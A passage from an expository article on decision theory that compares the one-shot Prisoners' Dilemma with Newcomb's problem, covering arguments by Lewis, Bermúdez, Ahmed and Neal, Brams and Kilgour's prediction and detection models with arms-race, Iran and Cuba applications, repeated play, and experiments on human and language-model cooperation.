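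Lewis's low threshold answers most of this argument. If the prisoners' choices match 60 percent of the time, whichever act is chosen, a prisoner can easily take the 40 percent chance of a mismatch seriously. Cooperating is still worth $600,000 on average, and defecting $401,000. Near-perfect replicas make mismatches very improbable, but a near-perfect predictor makes the same outcomes improbable in Newcomb's problem, so the two problems don't differ in this respect. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judged Bermúdez's argument unsound and Lewis's position correct.

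Bermúdez later objected that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a problem of strategic choice, in which each player by definition chooses without any knowledge of what the other has chosen. He concludes that a player can't treat the other's choice as probabilistically dependent on their own, whereas in Newcomb's problem the prediction does depend on the choice in this way. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls this dispute merely terminological. Two people can face these payoffs whatever we call the situation, and we can still ask what they should do. A player can also have evidence about the other's choice without knowing what it is.

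The objection has some substance under the usual assumptions of game theory, that each player is rational and knows that the other is. If rational players follow dominance, I can be certain that the other player will defect whatever I do. The other player's choice then matches mine with probability 1 if I defect and 0 if I cooperate, for an average of only 0.5. Expected utility therefore gives no reason to cooperate, and the game is one of Lewis's non-problems.

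Sobel had noticed a similar gap in 1985. You may be nearly certain that the other prisoner will do what you do, but only because you are nearly certain, for separate reasons, what each of you will do. If you had chosen differently, you might have no reason to think that the other prisoner had too. So each choice you could make has to be evidence that the other prisoner makes the same one, and confidence that you will match is not enough.

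### Ahmed's defense

The disagreement is partly about what "Newcomb's problem" means. In a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection of essays edited by Arif Ahmed, J. Dmitri Gallow explains that Bermúdez applies the name only to cases where evidential and causal decision theory lead to different choices. By this definition, Lewis's non-problem isn't a Newcomb problem.

Bermúdez also denies that realistic cases meet the definition. He argues that in such cases you can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before you choose, so your choice tells you nothing new. A prisoner who feels tempted to take the thousand, for example, can already infer that a similar prisoner probably feels the same temptation. If actually taking the money adds no further evidence, even an evidential theorist should take it.

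Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, considered an argument of this kind in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, in a passage that Neal quotes. Ahmed grants that it works if the prisoners share only an inclination, because each can notice the inclination before acting. But they might instead share a chancy mechanism for deliberating. Until you decide, you can't know how your reasoning will end, even if you know your initial beliefs and desires or which way you are leaning halfway through. You therefore have to treat either decision as a sign of what your partner will decide.

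This reply shows that the two theories can conflict, but not that they often do, and it requires the chancy steps to come out alike in both prisoners. If two people reason by the same mechanism but its results are independent, and each knows the odds, then one person's decision is no evidence of the other's. Neal similarly argues that the common factors influencing people's choices produce evidence only if the chooser doesn't fully know them.

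### How much evidence one choice provides

Neal's example shows how ordinary similarity could supply the evidence. Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorized a payment of $1 million to the other. Just before the money goes out, each gets the chance to replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Alice doesn't know what fraction of people like them would leave the payment alone. If she leaves hers, she has one more example of someone like them cooperating, so she should slightly raise her estimate of the chance that Sue will too.

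In Neal's model, evidential decision theory recommends cooperation as long as Alice's prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen fewer than 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated. The limit is this high because the payoff of a million is so much larger than the payoff of a thousand. For payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same calculation gives a limit of less than one previous case. So even if Lewis is right that every one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma has the form of a Newcomb problem, resemblance between strangers will often be too weak to make evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

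Lewis's average can also hide a large difference in the predictor's accuracy between the two acts. Neal imagines a predictor that is right about 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. The average is 0.55, well above 0.5005. One-boxing is worth $200,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000, so expected utility favors one box. But the one-boxer must leave a visible $1,000 behind while believing that the opaque box is probably empty.

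Neal wonders whether supposed evidential theorists would take one box in this case. The arithmetic is sound, because taking one box doubles the probability of a million from 10 to 20 percent. It is odd only if we expect a "reliable" predictor to be right about both those who take one box and those who take two. With Lewis's payoffs, the average of the predictor's two accuracies measures how much the probability of the million differs between the two acts. A predictor in Newcomb's problem can equalize these accuracies by randomizing some of its forecasts, but nobody can adjust how well Sue's choice matches Alice's. Neal suspects that people would cooperate in the equivalent Prisoners' Dilemma more readily than they would take one box here, so the puzzles might be equivalent for rational agents but not for everyone.

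Neal thinks a more fundamental difference is that the Prisoners' Dilemma has no *individual* predictions. If Sue is a fair simulation of Alice, she is just as good a simulation of Mary, another embezzler of the same type. He therefore compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which no one examines the particular chooser and the opaque box holds the million if most people in some population would take one box.

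Lewis could accept all this and call it inessential, since his argument requires only some process that could support a prediction. But the difference affects a popular argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer. If we pair embezzlers at random from a single population, cooperators and defectors meet cooperative partners equally often, and cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average. Cooperators can end up richer if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and each person meets someone from their own group, because cooperators are more likely than defectors to belong to a cooperative group. Neal would still defect, because no one's choice determines which group they belong to.

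## Later uses in arms control, game theory and experiments

Neal's embezzlers know nothing about each other except that they are the same type of person, whereas Brams was thinking of players who gather intelligence on each other. In his 1975 abstract, he names arms races and "tragedy-of-commons situations generally" as problems that mutual predictability might help to solve.

### Arms races and the commons

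An arms race is a Prisoners' Dilemma if cooperating means holding back and defecting means building more weapons. Each superpower would most like to arm while the other holds back (T), and would least like to hold back while the other arms (S). Both prefer mutual restraint (R) to an expensive race that leaves neither ahead (P). In his 1983 chapter on omniscience, Brams attributed the superpowers' ability to predict each other to their intelligence services, which had reconnaissance satellites and other detection equipment.

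Brams and Kilgour (2012), in *Inducible Games*, call satellites the most significant improvement in states' detection capabilities since the early 1960s. They cite President Lyndon Johnson's claim that space reconnaissance had saved enough military spending to pay for every other military and space program. But they add that concealment improved along with spying, so intelligence may be no more reliable now than when it depended on human agents alone. Spending on satellites is therefore weak evidence that either side could predict the other's choices accurately enough to pass Brams's threshold, which is 0.75 for payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

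In a tragedy of the commons, many people share a resource such as a pasture. Each gains by using more of it, but all lose if everyone does. A model with one leader and one follower has too few people for this case, so the following illustration, which is not Brams's own model, extends the leader's calculation to a group.

Suppose n people each have a dollar, which they can keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share. Your own dollar brings you back only 1.5/n dollars, so keeping it is the dominant choice, although everyone would end up with $1.50 if everyone contributed. Now suppose each of the others forecasts your choice with accuracy p and does whatever they expect you to do. Contributing raises each person's chance of contributing by 2p − 1, so it has the higher expected payoff when

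(1.5/n) × [1 + (n − 1)(2p − 1)] > 1.

The forecast accuracy p must be above 0.67 for two people, 0.75 for three and about 0.83 for a thousand. The required accuracy rises slowly, but a thousand people who each have to forecast all the others need 999,000 forecasts. Herders sharing a crowded pasture have no intelligence services to make these forecasts, so Brams's argument fits two superpowers much better.

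### From prediction to detection

Brams returned to the arms race in "The Geometry of the Arms Race" (1979), which he wrote with the mathematicians Morton Davis and Philip Straffin. Their model replaces prediction with detection. Each side detects the other's choice with some probability and cooperates conditionally.

The change can matter a great deal to a causal decision theorist, because a satellite photograph of missile silos, unlike a forecast, comes after someone has started to dig them. If the digging causes the photograph, and the photograph causes the other side to arm, the decision to dig is a cause of that arming as well as evidence of it. A causal theorist can then accept the leader's calculation, but the situation is no longer a Newcomb problem.

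Detection doesn't remove the follower's temptation to defect, because a side that sees from a photograph that the other has held back also sees an opportunity to get ahead. If both sides imitate what they detect, they can settle on mutual defection as easily as on mutual cooperation, which is the problem Howard's levels were meant to solve.

### A follower who commits

In 2012 Brams and Kilgour dealt with both problems by letting only one player, the follower, use a detector. The follower pledges to cooperate conditionally, based on what the detector signals about the leader's coming move, and the leader believes the pledge. Brams and Kilgour called this policy "probabilistic tit-for-tat". In ordinary tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, a player in a repeated game copies the other's previous move, whereas their version applies to a single play.

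The model also drops the assumption that the follower is equally good at recognizing both choices. Let p_C be the probability that the detector is right when the leader cooperates, and p_D the probability that it is right when the leader defects. The leader's expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: p_C R + (1 − p_C)S
- Defecting: p_D P + (1 − p_D)T

Cooperating is at least as good when

p_C(R − S) + p_D(T − P) ≥ T − S.

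For payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the condition is 2p_C + 2p_D ≥ 3, so the two accuracies must add up to at least 1.5. The reconstructed 1975 calculation gives the same total when the two accuracies differ. A detector that is right about 90 percent of cooperators and 60 percent of defectors is just good enough, but one that is right about 95 percent of cooperators and 50 percent of defectors is not.

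The two kinds of accuracy matter equally here only because R − S and T − P are both 2. With a bigger temptation payoff they come apart:

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Condition | Lowest p_D if p_C is 1 | Lowest p_C if p_D is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2p_C + 2p_D ≥ 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9, 3, 2, 1 | 2p_C + 7p_D ≥ 8 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

When secretly arming is worth 9, the follower has to catch at least 86 percent of defectors, however well it recognizes cooperators.

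A follower can often raise one probability by lowering the other. Analysts who treat every ambiguous photograph as a missile site will miss fewer sites but make more false accusations. Brams and Kilgour plot the available combinations as a curve and point out that in the Prisoners' Dilemma the whole curve may lie below the required level. For example, if a detector's two probabilities don't add up to more than 1.4 at any setting, it isn't good enough for payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

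The follower may not want a very accurate detector. When the leader cooperates, the follower's expected payoff is 4 − p_C and the leader's is 1 + 2p_C. Every mistaken signal of defection gives the follower what Brams and Kilgour call an "excuse" to defect and collect T. If p_D is 1, a p_C of 0.5 is just enough to keep the leader cooperating. The follower then gets 3.5 on average and the leader gets 2, the same as under mutual defection. They call this paradoxical, but it is also a practical weakness, since the leader can't easily tell whether the follower's mistake was honest.

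Brams and Kilgour apply the model to all 78 games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In 57 of these, the "conflict games", no outcome is best for both players. The follower can use the pledge to obtain a cooperative outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium in 20 of the 57, including the Prisoners' Dilemma. They reject four more candidates, among them the game of Chicken, because the follower would prefer an equilibrium it could reach by committing to one move. Some of the results are cooperative only in a loose sense. In 18 of the 20 games the follower gets its best outcome and the leader doesn't, and in six the leader gets only its second-worst. The Prisoners' Dilemma is one of the two games in which both players get their second-best.

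Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that advance information and a credible commitment change the structure of the classic dilemma. They also accept that once the leader has cooperated, keeping the pledge may not be the follower's best move, so they consider the follower's reputation for keeping its word crucial. But a reputation is valuable only to someone who expects further dealings, with this opponent or with others who are watching. In a Prisoners' Dilemma that really is played once, the model needs another way to bind the follower.

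### The same games without a commitment

In 2017 Brams and Kilgour took the commitment away, which is why their prediction games leave out the Prisoners' Dilemma.

Comparing the two papers isolates what the commitment does. Four of the 20 games from 2012 have mutual defection as their only equilibrium in pure strategies, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. They are the Prisoners' Dilemma and three games that Brams and Kilgour number 27, 28 and 48. The leader's payoffs are identical in all four, and so is the threshold of 0.75. Only the follower's payoffs differ:

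| Game | Both cooperate | Leader cooperates, follower defects | Leader defects, follower cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Game 27 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Game 28 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Game 48 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A follower who expects the leader to cooperate gains by cooperating too in games 27, 28 and 48, but loses by doing so in the Prisoners' Dilemma. The eight games in the 2017 model are those three and five that have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

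So accurate prediction can give the leader a reason to cooperate only if something makes the follower act on the prediction. The follower's preferences are enough in games 27, 28 and 48, but the Prisoners' Dilemma requires a commitment. This is a weaker claim than the one in the 1975 abstract, where Brams offered mutual predictability as a resolution of the dilemma. In both later papers, only one player predicts or detects.

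The disagreement about the leader remains even with a commitment or a willing follower. Defection is still dominant for the leader in games 27, 28 and 48, so a causal decision theorist would defect, for the same reason they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Brams and Kilgour simply assume that the leader maximizes expected payoff. The signal in the 2012 model concerns a choice the leader is about to make, so the objection applies there too unless the choice or the preparations for it cause the signal.

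### Iran and Cuba

Both papers apply their models to the conflict over Iran's nuclear program. Iran, as leader, decides whether to develop nuclear weapons, and Israel decides whether to attack. Israel would most like to refrain from attacking while Iran refrains from developing weapons, but it would rather attack than let Iran build one.

In 2012 Brams and Kilgour considered two possibilities for Iran. If it prefers mutual restraint to developing weapons and being attacked, the conflict is game 27, and Israel's intelligence must be at least 75 percent accurate to induce Iran to hold back when the ranks serve as payoffs. If the preference is slight, with payoffs of 4, 3.1, 3 and 1, the requirement rises to 97 percent. If Iran has the opposite preference, no degree of accuracy will induce it to hold back.

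They wrote that a peaceful resolution would make it likely that game 27 had been played. Iran reached an agreement with six world powers and the European Union in July 2015, and in 2017 Brams and Kilgour presented game 27 as a plausible explanation. But if the outcome is the evidence for Iran's preferences, it can't also be a test of the model. They concede that sanctions, which are not in the game, seem to have been a major factor, and the Israeli government vehemently opposed the agreement. The restraint did not last, as the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

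Their other case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union chooses between withdrawing and keeping its missiles, and the United States between a blockade and an air strike. Brams and Kilgour reject the usual comparison with Chicken. They cite statements by John and Robert Kennedy as evidence that the United States preferred a blockade if the Soviets were withdrawing the missiles and an air strike if they were keeping them. With those preferences, the United States wants to act on its prediction of the Soviet choice, and the Soviet Union should withdraw if that prediction is more than 50 percent accurate. Brams and Kilgour themselves mention that the history fits the model poorly in one respect, since the Soviets were responding to a blockade they could see. They may have withdrawn because of the threat of a later air strike, which doesn't require a prediction by either side.

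Neither conflict is a Prisoners' Dilemma in these models, so they illustrate how prediction might support cooperation when the follower already wants to reciprocate. In the superpower arms race, the example Brams started with, cooperation still depends on a commitment.

### Repeated play

If the same players will meet again, the prospect of future games can partly replace a commitment. Schmidt-Petri uses this to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He thinks Nozick's story could describe either a single game or a repeated one, so each side may be right about the version it has in mind.

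A standard calculation shows when repetition makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability d, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates expects a total of R/(1 − d). One who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is one half for payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only 0.001 for the Newcomb payoffs. Neither player has to predict the other's choice, because each can see what the other did in the previous round.

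Schmidt-Petri also offers an explanation for the predictor's accuracy. The Prisoners' Dilemma is symmetric, so two players who both maximize their payoffs will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly. Accurate prediction is therefore unsurprising and doesn't require a supernatural predictor.

This explains why the two choices match, but it gives a player in a single game no reason to cooperate, because Sobel's point about being separately certain of each player's choice applies here. The explanation also requires a predictor with the chooser's payoffs, which Nozick's predictor doesn't have. It plausibly explains why one-boxing appeals to people, though many one-boxers would stand by their answer after hearing that the game will never be repeated.

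### What players do when they don't know the other's move

Experiments can show whether people reason as these arguments suppose, though not whether cooperation is rational. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) compared subjects' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the opponent had competed, when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and when they didn't know the opponent's move. Many subjects competed in both cases where they knew the move but cooperated when they didn't.

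The psychologists called this kind of reversal a disjunction effect. The encyclopedia article *Non-consequential reasoning* describes a simpler example, in which people are willing to play a second game if they know they won the first or know they lost it, but not if they don't know the result. Such choices appear to violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If you would choose an act knowing that an event had happened, and would also choose it knowing that it had not, you should choose it without knowing. Dominance reasoning in the Prisoners' Dilemma has the same form.

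Shafir and Tversky argue that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each branch of the decision, and they explain one-boxing in Newcomb's problem the same way. A one-boxer would presumably take both boxes if they could see into the opaque one, whether it was full or empty, and takes only one because its contents are hidden.

An evidential decision theorist would expect the same pattern without any failure of reasoning. On this view, you should defect once you know what your opponent did, because your own choice is no longer evidence about theirs. Until then it may be evidence, and you should cooperate if the evidence is strong enough. Savage's principle assumes that the probability of each state is the same whatever you do, which the evidential theorist denies. The reversal fits both explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter could vary how strongly the two players'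 choices are correlated and see whether cooperation begins near the threshold that expected utility implies.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design on language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, they told nine models how similar their decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They cite neither Brams nor Lewis's 1979 paper, but they frame the choice as a dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, and one of their similarity scores measures how often two models agree about Newcomb-like problems. If the score is the probability that the other player will make the same change of plan as you, expected utility favors cooperation above 50 percent, which is equivalent to Brams's 0.75 for these payoffs. Six models always defected at 0 percent,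 reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its written reasoning tended to treat the other player's choice as beyond its control. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated at high scores when the prompt attributed the scores to random coin tosses, which are no evidence of what the other player will do.
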